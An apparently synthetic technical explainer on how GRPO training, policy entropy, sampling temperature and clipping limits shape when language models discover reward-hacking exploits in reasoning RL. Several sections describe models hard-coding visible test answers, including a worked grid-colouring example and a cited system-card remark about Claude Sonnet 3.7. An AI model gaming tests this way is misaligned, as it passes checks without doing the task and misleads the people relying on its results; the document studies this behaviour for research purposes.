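# Entropy collapse, sampling temperature and exploration bonuses as controls on exploit discovery in reasoning RL

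## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks samples and reinforces responses

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model answers a mathematics problem and a script compares the answer with the known one, or the model writes code and unit tests run it. Responses that pass earn a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, brought the method wide attention. DeepSeek trained a base model on automatic rewards alone, without the customary fine-tuning on worked solutions. The model's average first-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

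*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a survey of reward design, places RLVR beside training on human preferences and training on another AI's judgements. The latter two methods often rely on a second neural network that predicts how good a response is. DeepSeek did not use such networks for its reasoning tasks because it had found that models tend to exploit the networks' errors during large-scale training. A test script leaves less room for such exploitation, but it covers only the inputs written into it, so a program can pass a handful of tests without solving the intended problem.

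### Two ways to pass the same tests

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) deliberately built a training environment with a gap of this kind. They took 950 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, left the example tests visible in the prompt, and asked for the most minimal code that would pass them. Any program that passed the visible examples received full reward.

One of the problems is to count the ways to colour an m by n grid with three colours so that no two neighbouring cells match. A correct program would list the valid colourings of a single column, work out which columns can stand next to each other, and use this to count the colourings of the whole grid column by column. One program that the model wrote instead hard-codes the answers to the examples. It returns 3 for a grid of one cell, 6 for one by two, 580,986 for five by five, and 0 for every other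 grid.

A response like this, which passes the check without doing the intended task, is an exploit, while one that passes by doing the task is an honest solution. Models also hard-code answers in environments that researchers have not rigged. Anthropic named hard-coding as an example of reward hacking in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the passage, which Taucher (2025) quoted on a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant, the company wrote that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to take such shortcuts.

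To count exploits, researchers need a second, better check that is not used in the reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on competitive programming problems against an incomplete test suite, then scored the same programs with a complete one. They call a program a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the training tests and below 0.1 on the complete tests. A program that scores below 0.8 on the training tests is an ordinary failure. They label a program "narrow-honest" if it satisfies the training tests and its score on the complete tests falls between those of the hacks and the fully correct programs.

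Deng and colleagues define hacking differently. In their visible-examples environment, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the other, hidden tests. A partly correct algorithm that passes the examples is classified as "other", even though it earns the same reward as a hard-coded program. Hacking rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

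### One training step

Most of the training runs discussed here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" of the field. A single GRPO step on the grid problem goes as follows.

The model first writes several complete responses to the same prompt. It builds each response one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's rule for choosing tokens is the policy. A complete response sampled in training is called a rollout. Deng and colleagues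 sample 16 rollouts for each of 16 prompts per step by default, DeepSeek sampled 16 for each of 32 questions, and Shao and colleagues sampled 64 per question.

The check then scores each finished rollout. In the *SimHack* environments, a program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3 if it passes either the full test suite or the weaker check that the loophole exposes. The legitimate column-counting program and the list of three remembered answers both earn 3.5. The reward arrives only at the end of the response, so the score doesn't show which lines of the program earned it.

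Next the algorithm compares the rollouts with one another. The advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group. Suppose that of 16 programs for the grid problem three are honest solutions, one is the hard-coded version, and twelve compile but fail. The rewards are four times 3.5 and twelve times 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30. Each of the four passing programs gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The exploit receives the same push as the honest solutions, and every token in it receives that push equally.

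When the reward takes two values, as here, the advantage depends only on the fraction *p* of the group that passes. A passing rollout gets √((1−p)/p). If the hard-coded program had been the only one of the 16 to pass, its advantage would have been 3.87, more than twice its actual value. If all 16 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points this out for groups in which every answer is correct. The same is true of a group of sixteen failures or sixteen exploits.

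### The GRPO objective

The last part of the step changes the weights. GRPO looks for weights θ that increase the following quantity:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

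Here *q* is the prompt, *o*ᵢ is the *i*-th rollout and *T*ᵢ is its length in tokens. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and the groups of rollouts sampled for them. Each *J*ᵢ is an average over the tokens of one rollout, and *J* averages the *J*ᵢ over the group. The policy π_old is the model as it was when it sampled the rollouts, and π_θ is the model being updated.

The probability ratio ρ is the probability that the revised model gives to token *t* in its context, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since sampling. The basic objective multiplies this ratio by the advantage, so increasing the objective means making tokens from above-average rollouts more likely and tokens from below-average rollouts less likely.

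The clipping limits, 1−ε and 1+ε, restrain that incentive. Suppose ε is 0.2, which *DAPO* describes as the default in most algorithms, and a token had a probability of 0.10 when it was sampled. The objective stops improving once the token's probability rises to 0.12 if its rollout has a positive advantage, or falls to 0.08 if the advantage is negative. The limits matter only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, because before the first update the two policies are identical and every ratio equals 1. Clipping therefore had no effect for Shao and colleagues, who made one update per batch, while *DAPO* used 16.

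The final term is optional. D_KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the one from which training started. GRPO estimates it token by token as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

which is zero when both models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much a given distance costs. Practice here varies a good deal. Shao and colleagues used 0.04. DeepSeek used 0.001 for its later reasoning model and also replaced the reference with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so that the model could keep moving. The *DAPO* team dropped the term, on the argument that training for long chains of reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway, and according to *On the optimization dynamics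 of RLVR* many implementations likewise set β to zero.

After each update, the trainer samples new rollouts from the revised model. A response that gained probability in one step is therefore more likely to be sampled in the next, where its probability can rise again.

### Policy entropy and temperature

How much the rollouts in a group differ depends on how the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy puts a number on that spread. For one position in the text, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes it as a sum over every token *v* in the vocabulary:

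$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

where *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at position *t*, given the prompt and the text so far.

Suppose the model has just written the header of the grid function and only three tokens are plausible next. One starts the column-counting method (probability 0.70), one starts a different, slower algorithm (0.20), and one starts the list of remembered answers (0.10). With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10, the maximum for three options. If training shifted the probabilities to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, entropy would fall to 0.11, and in most groups of 16 rollouts, all 16 would start the same way.

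Policy entropy extends token entropy from one position to the whole model. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines it as the average token entropy over the model's sampled responses to the training prompts. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) start from the expected surprise of an entire response, which sums the surprise of each token and so grows with length. Their plots of training runs also show the average per token.

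Training changes entropy by changing the model's weights, whereas temperature changes only how tokens are sampled. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, and the sampler divides all the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward tokens that were already likely, and higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more frequent. The effect on the three tokens above is as follows.

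| Temperature | Column-counting method | Slower algorithm | Remembered answers | Entropy of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 81.4% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 64.5% | 22.7% | 12.8% | 0.88 |

Deng and colleagues sampled their training rollouts at a temperature of 0.7, and DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 1. In this invented example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 doubles the frequency of the token that begins the exploit. It also raises the frequency of the slower algorithm, which is a legitimate solution.

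### First discovery and onset

First discovery is the first training step at which the model samples an exploit and the check rewards it. Onset is the first step at which exploits exceed a stated share of the rollouts. One rewarded exploit among hundreds of rollouts changes the model only a little, so onset can come long after first discovery, or not at all.

The share is a convention that varies between studies. Deng and colleagues date onset to the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Beigi and colleagues require a hack rate of at least 0.25 at two consecutive evaluations, a threshold their main training run crossed at about step 164. For the same run, the first rule would generally give a later date than the second.

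*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes experiments with planted exploits. A model with one billion parameters was trained on short writing tasks with a hidden reward for an arbitrary word, such as "silver", that the prompt never mentioned. The paper concludes that the model must start with a nonzero probability of producing the word, and that rollouts in the same batch must differ in whether they contain it. If none of them does, the hidden reward creates no advantage for the update to amplify. Likewise, GRPO cannot reward the hard-coded grid program until the model has written it.

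Developers want varied rollouts for reasons unrelated to exploits. In its first GRPO runs, the *DAPO* team saw policy entropy drop quickly while the responses in some groups became nearly identical, a pattern that researchers call entropy collapse. According to Petrenko and colleagues, the model then concentrates on solutions that were already likely and neglects correct ones that were less likely. Common countermeasures include a higher upper clipping limit, an entropy bonus in the objective, a bonus for unusual responses and a higher sampling temperature, all of which aim to keep unlikely text in the rollouts. For the grid problem, that text could be either a correct algorithm that the model seldom writes or three remembered answers, and the check gives both the same reward. Measures that keep sampling varied might therefore also bring exploits sooner.

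## Why policy entropy falls during training

In GRPO runs without countermeasures, most of the fall in policy entropy comes near the start. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, and 94% in the first 800. Accuracy on held-out problems rose at almost the same pace, with 76% of the gain in the first 200 steps and over 93% in the first 800.

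*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* reports how entropy changed during the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba. Entropy began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon approached zero. The curve looked much the same whether the trainer made eight updates from each batch of rollouts or one. Clipping has no effect when there is only one update per batch, so it cannot be the only cause of the drop, though it can alter how fast entropy falls.

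The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a model trained on one or a few GPUs to answer questions with a search tool. Its entropy collapsed at step 30.

### How one update changes entropy

Take a single position in the text, where the model turns a logit *z*(*a*) for each token *a* into a probability π(*a*). If one logit rises slightly and the others stay put, entropy changes at the rate

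$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z(a)}=-\pi(a)\,\big[\log\pi(a)+H\big]$$

The bracket is positive when π(*a*) is greater than e^(−H). In the earlier grid example, three tokens had probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and entropy was 0.80, so the threshold is 0.45. Only the token that starts the column-counting method is above it, so raising that token's probability would lower entropy. Raising the probability of the token for the slower algorithm or for the remembered answers would increase entropy.

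Adding up these effects over the whole vocabulary gives the central result of Cui and colleagues, who adapted it from earlier work by Jiacai Liu:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z(a)\big)$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. Entropy therefore falls when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

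Which logits rise depends on the training algorithm. Under the policy gradient, the basic rule from which GRPO derives, the expected change in a token's logit is

$$\Delta z(a)=\eta\,\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where η is the learning rate and *A*(*a*) is the average advantage of responses that continue with token *a*. The factor π(*a*) appears because the model samples likely tokens more often, so they receive more of the updates. Putting this into the covariance gives

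$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Policy entropy falls when tokens that are already likely have high advantage or when unlikely tokens have low advantage, and it rises when an unlikely token has high advantage.

The derivation makes several simplifications. It treats the logit of each token in each context as an independent parameter. A real model computes all its logits from shared weights, so an update on one response also shifts the probabilities of others. The derivation keeps only first-order terms, which is reasonable for small steps. It also ignores that a changed policy will write different texts and so reach different contexts. *CE-GPPO* (2025), which sets out the derivation line by line, also assumes that advantages average zero over the tokens available in each context. GRPO centres rewards over a group of whole responses, which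 does not guarantee this at each position. Where the average is not zero, *A*(*a*) must be read as the advantage relative to the average in that context.

The formula does not require the covariance to be positive. Cui and colleagues attribute the positive sign early in training to calibration, meaning that the answers to which a model assigns high probability tend to be correct. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch and treated each whole response as a single action, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy prompts than on hard ones, as expected if calibration is the cause.

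A small number of tokens seem to account for much of the collapse. At the first training step, a per-token version of the measure averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

### Two correct answers, unequal gains

A small example shows why training can favour one correct answer over another when both earn full reward. Suppose that a model gives three possible answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the first two are correct. The average reward is 0.9, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.1 and the wrong one has −0.9. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which multiplies all three by the same factor.) With η set to 1, one expected update does the following:

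| Answer | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct | 0.600 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
| Second, correct | 0.300 | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| Third, wrong | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

The first answer's logit rises twice as much as the second's only because the model samples it twice as often. The second answer's logit also rises, but by less than the probability-weighted average of 0.036, so that answer loses a little probability. Entropy drops from 0.898 to 0.874, which matches the drop of 0.024 that the covariance formula predicts.

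If the expected updates continue until the wrong answer's probability is down to 1%, the correct answers have probabilities of about 79% and 20%. Their ratio has risen from 2:1 to about 4:1, even though the check scores both the same. The ratio grows because the expected change in each logit includes the factor π(*a*). Under the natural policy gradient, which takes more computation and is seldom used for language models, logit changes are proportional to the advantage alone, so the expected updates would leave the ratio at 2:1.

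If only the third answer passed the check instead, the logit changes would be −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09, and entropy would rise by about 0.024. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the same pattern for whole responses, where rewarding likely responses sharpens the policy and rewarding unlikely ones flattens it. Reinforcing an exploit that the model rarely writes would therefore tend to raise entropy at first, as would reinforcing a rare honest solution. Entropy would fall again only once the rewarded response had become common.

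### How accurate the approximation is

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort individual token updates by the token's probability and the sign of its advantage:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

On this account, entropy collapses when updates that lower it keep outweighing those that raise it. The token-level estimates in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* support this. The estimated net change in entropy was strongly negative over the first 50 steps, then moved towards zero once little entropy remained.

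Hao and colleagues agree with Cui and colleagues about the direction of these effects but dispute the accuracy of Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate. They compared predicted and actual changes in entropy at individual tokens on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The covariance estimate had a correlation of at most 0.05 with the actual changes, while their own formula, which also accounts for clipping and for the entropy of each context, reached about 0.4. They attribute the estimate's low correlation to its assumption that entropy is the same across all prompts in a batch.

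The covariance predicted entropy changes much better in a later test. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) computed it over the full vocabulary between successive checkpoints of 11 training runs. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in predicting the size of the change was 12.7%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues tested the general formula, which takes the change in logits as given. Hao and colleagues got poor results from an estimate that uses advantages in place of the logit changes and applies to single tokens instead of averages over many. The covariance seems to be a good explanation of why average entropy falls, but a poor predictor of how one token's update will change entropy.

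### Positive advantages, repeated updates and narrow data

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) investigated which parts of training contribute most to the fall in entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and changed one setting at a time.

When a sampled token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability and lowers the probability of every alternative. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, these updates tend to concentrate the distribution further. A negative advantage does the opposite, moving probability from the sampled token to the alternatives.

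Jin and colleagues checked this by training one model without negative-advantage tokens and another without positive-advantage tokens. The table gives each model's entropy and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 sampled responses per problem. Before training, accuracy was 20.4%.

| Training setting | Policy entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
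| GRPO, two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Positive advantages reweighted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% |

Training without negative advantages produced the most severe collapse, and training without positive ones pushed entropy well above its initial value of about 0.37. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained on only correct or only incorrect responses. Accuracy was similar in the two runs despite a sixty-fold difference in entropy. (The initial value is itself higher than the 0.25 mentioned above for the same base model, so entropy levels from different studies are hard to compare directly.)

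The number of updates per batch matters because every update after the first uses off-policy data, meaning rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. Going from one update to four cut entropy from 0.118 to 0.018. It also raised the reward on the training problems, but accuracy on the benchmarks improved by less than one percentage point. With a higher upper clipping limit, however, entropy rose during training and additional updates made it rise faster, so reusing a batch seems to amplify whichever change in entropy is already happening.

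Entropy also fell further when the training data was less varied. Jin and colleagues built smaller training sets of several sizes, picking the problems for each size either at random or from clusters of similar ones. Entropy went down as the sets shrank, and at every size except 5,031 problems it was lower for the clustered sets than for the random ones. Accuracy dropped only slightly, and a model trained on 616 clustered problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000.

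As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose multiplying the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the best-performing version, λ starts at zero and changes at each step, rising by 0.05 when entropy is above a target of 0.2 and falling by 0.05 when it is below. This kept entropy near the target and gave the highest mathematics average of the entropy-control methods they compared, though it beat plain GRPO by only 0.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark outside the training domain, the reweighted model scored 6.9%, compared with 12.4% for plain GRPO.

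Jin and colleagues evaluated the method on benchmark accuracy, not on exploits, but part of its effect on exploits can be inferred from the update rule. A rewarded exploit normally has a positive advantage, so λ scales down its reinforcement just as it does for a legitimate solution. At λ = 0 neither is reinforced directly, and both can become more likely only as training makes failed responses less likely. The method should therefore slow the spread of an exploit once the model has found one. But it also keeps sampling varied, which might help the model find an exploit, so the net effect is hard to predict.

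### Whether reward has to cost entropy

Since accuracy rises while entropy falls, it is tempting to think that a model pays for one with the other. Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to this relation in their runs without entropy control:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

In the equation *R* = −*a* exp(*H*) + *b*, *R* is accuracy on held-out problems, *H* is policy entropy, and *a* and *b* are coefficients fitted to each model and dataset. Because the relationship is exponential, the same drop in entropy raises accuracy more early in training than late. A drop from 1.0 to 0.5 adds about 1.07*a*, and a drop from 0.5 to zero adds about 0.65*a*. At zero entropy, the predicted accuracy is *b* − *a*, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling on what further training can achieve.

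When fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, the curve relating accuracy to policy entropy predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for the same model. But Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy data.

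The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that accuracy gains come with a loss of entropy when nothing is done to maintain it, but don't require that loss. They used an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy drops below its pre-training value of 0.37. Entropy ended at 0.31 and average mathematics accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 0.018 and 45.0% for plain GRPO. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites evidence in the other direction, from work in which researchers trained models to minimise entropy and performance still improved.

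We can also learn little about exploits from the curve. Cui and colleagues chose automatically checked tasks to avoid reward hacking, and *R* is a score on separate problems. A model that learned to hard-code visible test cases could lose entropy and gain training reward while its score on new problems stayed flat.

### Entropy among rewarded and failed responses

Yu and colleagues argued that these findings conflict because the average mixes several kinds of uncertainty. High total entropy, they concluded, is neither necessary nor sufficient for good training, and what matters is where the remaining uncertainty lies. For a check that returns 1 or 0, the entropy of complete responses splits exactly:

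$$H(Y)=H(R)+p_{+}H(Y\mid R=1)+p_{-}H(Y\mid R=0)$$

*Y* is the response, *R* is its reward, and *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities of passing and failing. *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about whether the response will pass. The other two terms measure the variety among responses that pass and among those that fail, weighted by *p*₊ and *p*₋ respectively.

In the three-answer example, entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.55 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%. About 0.27 of that fall comes from greater certainty that the answer will pass, which is the intended result of training. Only about 0.08 comes from lost variety between the two correct answers. A plot of total entropy would show a steep decline but not this split.

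Yu and colleagues compared GRPO with five other training objectives on Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their results suggest that high entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a competent model. GTPO, a GRPO variant, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the resulting models still solved 61.0% and 71.0% of problems on the MATH500 benchmark, against 63.8% and 71.8% for GRPO. KL-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that restrains the tokens with the highest covariance, kept more entropy late in training than several of the other objectives. It had the best average of all six at 7 billion parameters, but at 3 billion its average was only 0.3 points above that of the untrained model.

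The exact rankings deserve little weight because Yu and colleagues ran each objective only once per model size, and one problem on the AIME benchmarks is worth 3.3 percentage points. The GTPO result does not depend on close rankings, but it concerns only the accuracy of the model's most probable answer. GTPO also kept the smallest share of the base model's variety of correct strategies, 84% and 86% at the two sizes. Some of the entropy it removed was evidently useful for finding different solutions, even if the model did not need it on a first attempt.

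Failed responses generally had higher token entropy than successful ones. To rule out differences between problems as the cause, Yu and colleagues compared both kinds of response on the same 40 to 57 problems. Average entropy was higher for failures in all 12 models, and the difference was statistically clear in 10. High entropy may therefore mean that a model has many ways of getting a problem wrong, not necessarily many ways of getting it right.

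Exploits fall on the rewarded side of this split. Yu and colleagues note that a reward of 1 shows only that the check accepted the answer, not that the reasoning was valid. They therefore use a language model to divide the rewarded responses further, into valid and invalid ones. In a coding environment with weak tests, a hard-coded program is rewarded but invalid. It adds to the variety among successes just as a second legitimate algorithm would, so a developer who tracked only entropy and reward could not tell the two apart.

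Suppose the first answer in the three-answer example is an honest program and the second is a hard-coded exploit. The expected updates then reduce the exploit from 30% to about 20% of responses while removing the failures. If the exploit instead starts at 60%, it grows to 79%, and the honest program shrinks from 30% to 20%. The entropy and reward curves are identical in both cases.

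## Clipping limits, entropy terms and KL penalties

Entropy collapse comes from the way GRPO updates the model, so most remedies change the update. Developers raise the upper clipping limit, add an entropy term to the objective, restrict updates on the few tokens that reduce entropy the most, or penalise distance from the starting model. These controls can change how strongly the trainer reinforces rollouts the model has already sampled and, through the revised weights, what the model samples later. For example, a higher clipping limit could make the hard-coded grid program become common faster once it has passed the tests, but it cannot make the model write that program in the current batch.

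### Raising the upper clipping limit

The *DAPO* team argued that the usual clipping limits favour tokens that are already likely. The limits are proportional to a token's old probability, so an unlikely token has very little room to grow from one batch of rollouts:

| Probability when sampled | Upper limit at ε = 0.2 | Upper limit at ε = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
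| 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.15 |

Clipping never limits increases in the probability of the token at 0.90, because no probability can exceed 1. The token at 0.01 reaches its limit after a gain of 0.002. In the team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. The team therefore raised the upper limit to 0.28, a change it named clip-higher. It left the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would let the trainer push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

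Clipping removes the gradient from a token that has passed the limit, but the token's probability can still drift further because updates on other tokens change the same weights.

The small difference between 0.012 and 0.0128 compounds over batches. If a token's probability rose by the maximum the clip allows in every batch, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 under the lower setting and 16 under the higher one. These counts are minimums because a token with probability 0.01 appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts. The arithmetic is the same whether the token begins a correct but unusual algorithm or a list of remembered answers. Clip-higher should therefore speed up the early spread of rare exploits as well as rare honest solutions. This is an inference from the update rule, since *DAPO* trained on mathematics problems with integer answers and did not count exploits.

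Clip-higher has no effect when there is only one update per batch, because clipping is then inactive. This is the main objection to clip-higher in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, which introduces the OPEFO method.

*DAPO*'s ablation added its techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring responses that ran past the length limit raised the score to 36%, and clip-higher raised it to 38%. A graded penalty for overlong responses, a loss averaged over tokens instead of responses, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 41%, 42% and 50%. Clip-higher therefore added two of the twenty points, but it may have contributed more, because dynamic sampling discards prompts on which all rollouts pass or all fail, and such prompts become more common when rollouts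 are nearly identical.

Other results are also positive but uneven. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), clip-higher raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 24.4% to 30.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only from 15.9% to 16.5% for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems selected for their relevance to a target benchmark, and describe a higher upper clipping limit as essential for learning there.

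Chen and colleagues object that a uniform increase also gives more room to tokens that are already fairly likely, such as the one at 0.75 in the table, so they shrink the limit as a token's probability grows. Their best-performing schedule for Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts with extra room for unlikely tokens in successful responses, which raises entropy, and removes it over the first half of training. In the second half, it gradually relaxes the lower limit for unlikely tokens in failed responses, which lowers entropy again. This schedule scored 33.1% on AIME 2024.

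### Why the two limits have opposite effects

Clip-higher raises entropy by weakening the clipping at the upper limit, so that clipping must itself lower entropy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out why, and showed that clipping at the lower limit does the reverse. For a natural policy gradient step at one position in the text, their result can be written as

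$$\Delta H\approx\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}[A\,S]+\mathbb{E}[A^{-}S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}]-\mathbb{E}[A^{+}S\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}]\Big),\qquad S(a)=-\log\pi(a)-H$$

*S* measures how much more surprising a token is than the average token at that position. *A*⁺ is the size of a positive advantage and *A*⁻ the size of a negative one, and each is zero otherwise. The indicators equal 1 for tokens whose ratio is below the lower limit or above the upper one. The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping, the second is the effect of clipping from below, and the third is that of clipping from above.

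The signs of the last two effects depend on which tokens hit the limits. If those tokens are more surprising than average, *S* is positive. Clipping from below then raises entropy because it stops unlikely tokens from losing probability, and clipping from above lowers entropy because it stops them from gaining probability.

Language models meet this condition because one token usually has most of the probability. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave a single token a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of the positions it visited in grade-school mathematics problems before training, and at 97% after 360 steps. The probability of such a token can hardly change by 20% in either direction, so the tokens that reach the limits are the unlikely ones. As a check, Park and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model, whose next-token distributions were almost flat. Its entropy changed by only about 0.00005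 over 30 passes through the data, even with limits ten times tighter than usual.

To separate the effect of clipping from that of learning, Park and colleagues also trained models on random rewards. A coin toss decided whether each response passed, so advantages were unrelated to the tokens and the first term of the equation averaged zero. Entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models when the upper and lower clipping limits were equal. Tightening the lower limit or relaxing the upper one raised entropy. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not change the pattern.

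Their most direct test used true rewards and the optimiser developers use in practice. They ran the same second update on four identical copies of a partly trained model, one without clipping, one with only the lower limit, one with only the upper limit, and one with both. On average over 18 such comparisons, clipping from below raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 in a single update, and clipping from above lowered it by about 0.0015. With equal limits, clipping therefore lowers entropy overall.

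True rewards add their own downward pressure, because training suppresses wrong responses. Entropy fell even when Park and colleagues removed the upper limit altogether, only more slowly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they measured how this affected pass@32, the probability that at least one of 32 sampled responses is correct:

| Clipping during training | Pass@32, four benchmarks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
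| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of about 3 to 5 points for pass@32. The gain from removing the upper limit is reasonably clear, but the loss from removing the lower one is within the noise. Removing the upper limit barely changed average accuracy, so the model kept more ways of reaching a correct answer without becoming more reliable.

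Setting the lower limit too small can also make entropy grow out of control. In a search over 15 pairs of limits with a smaller model, this happened with every upper limit tested when the lower limit was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* provides evidence against clipping as the explanation for why random rewards improved the scores of Qwen mathematics models. Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported these gains and attributed them to clipping at the upper limit, which they thought amplified answers the model already favoured. *Exploration vs Exploitation* repeated the training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it, as Park and colleagues would predict.

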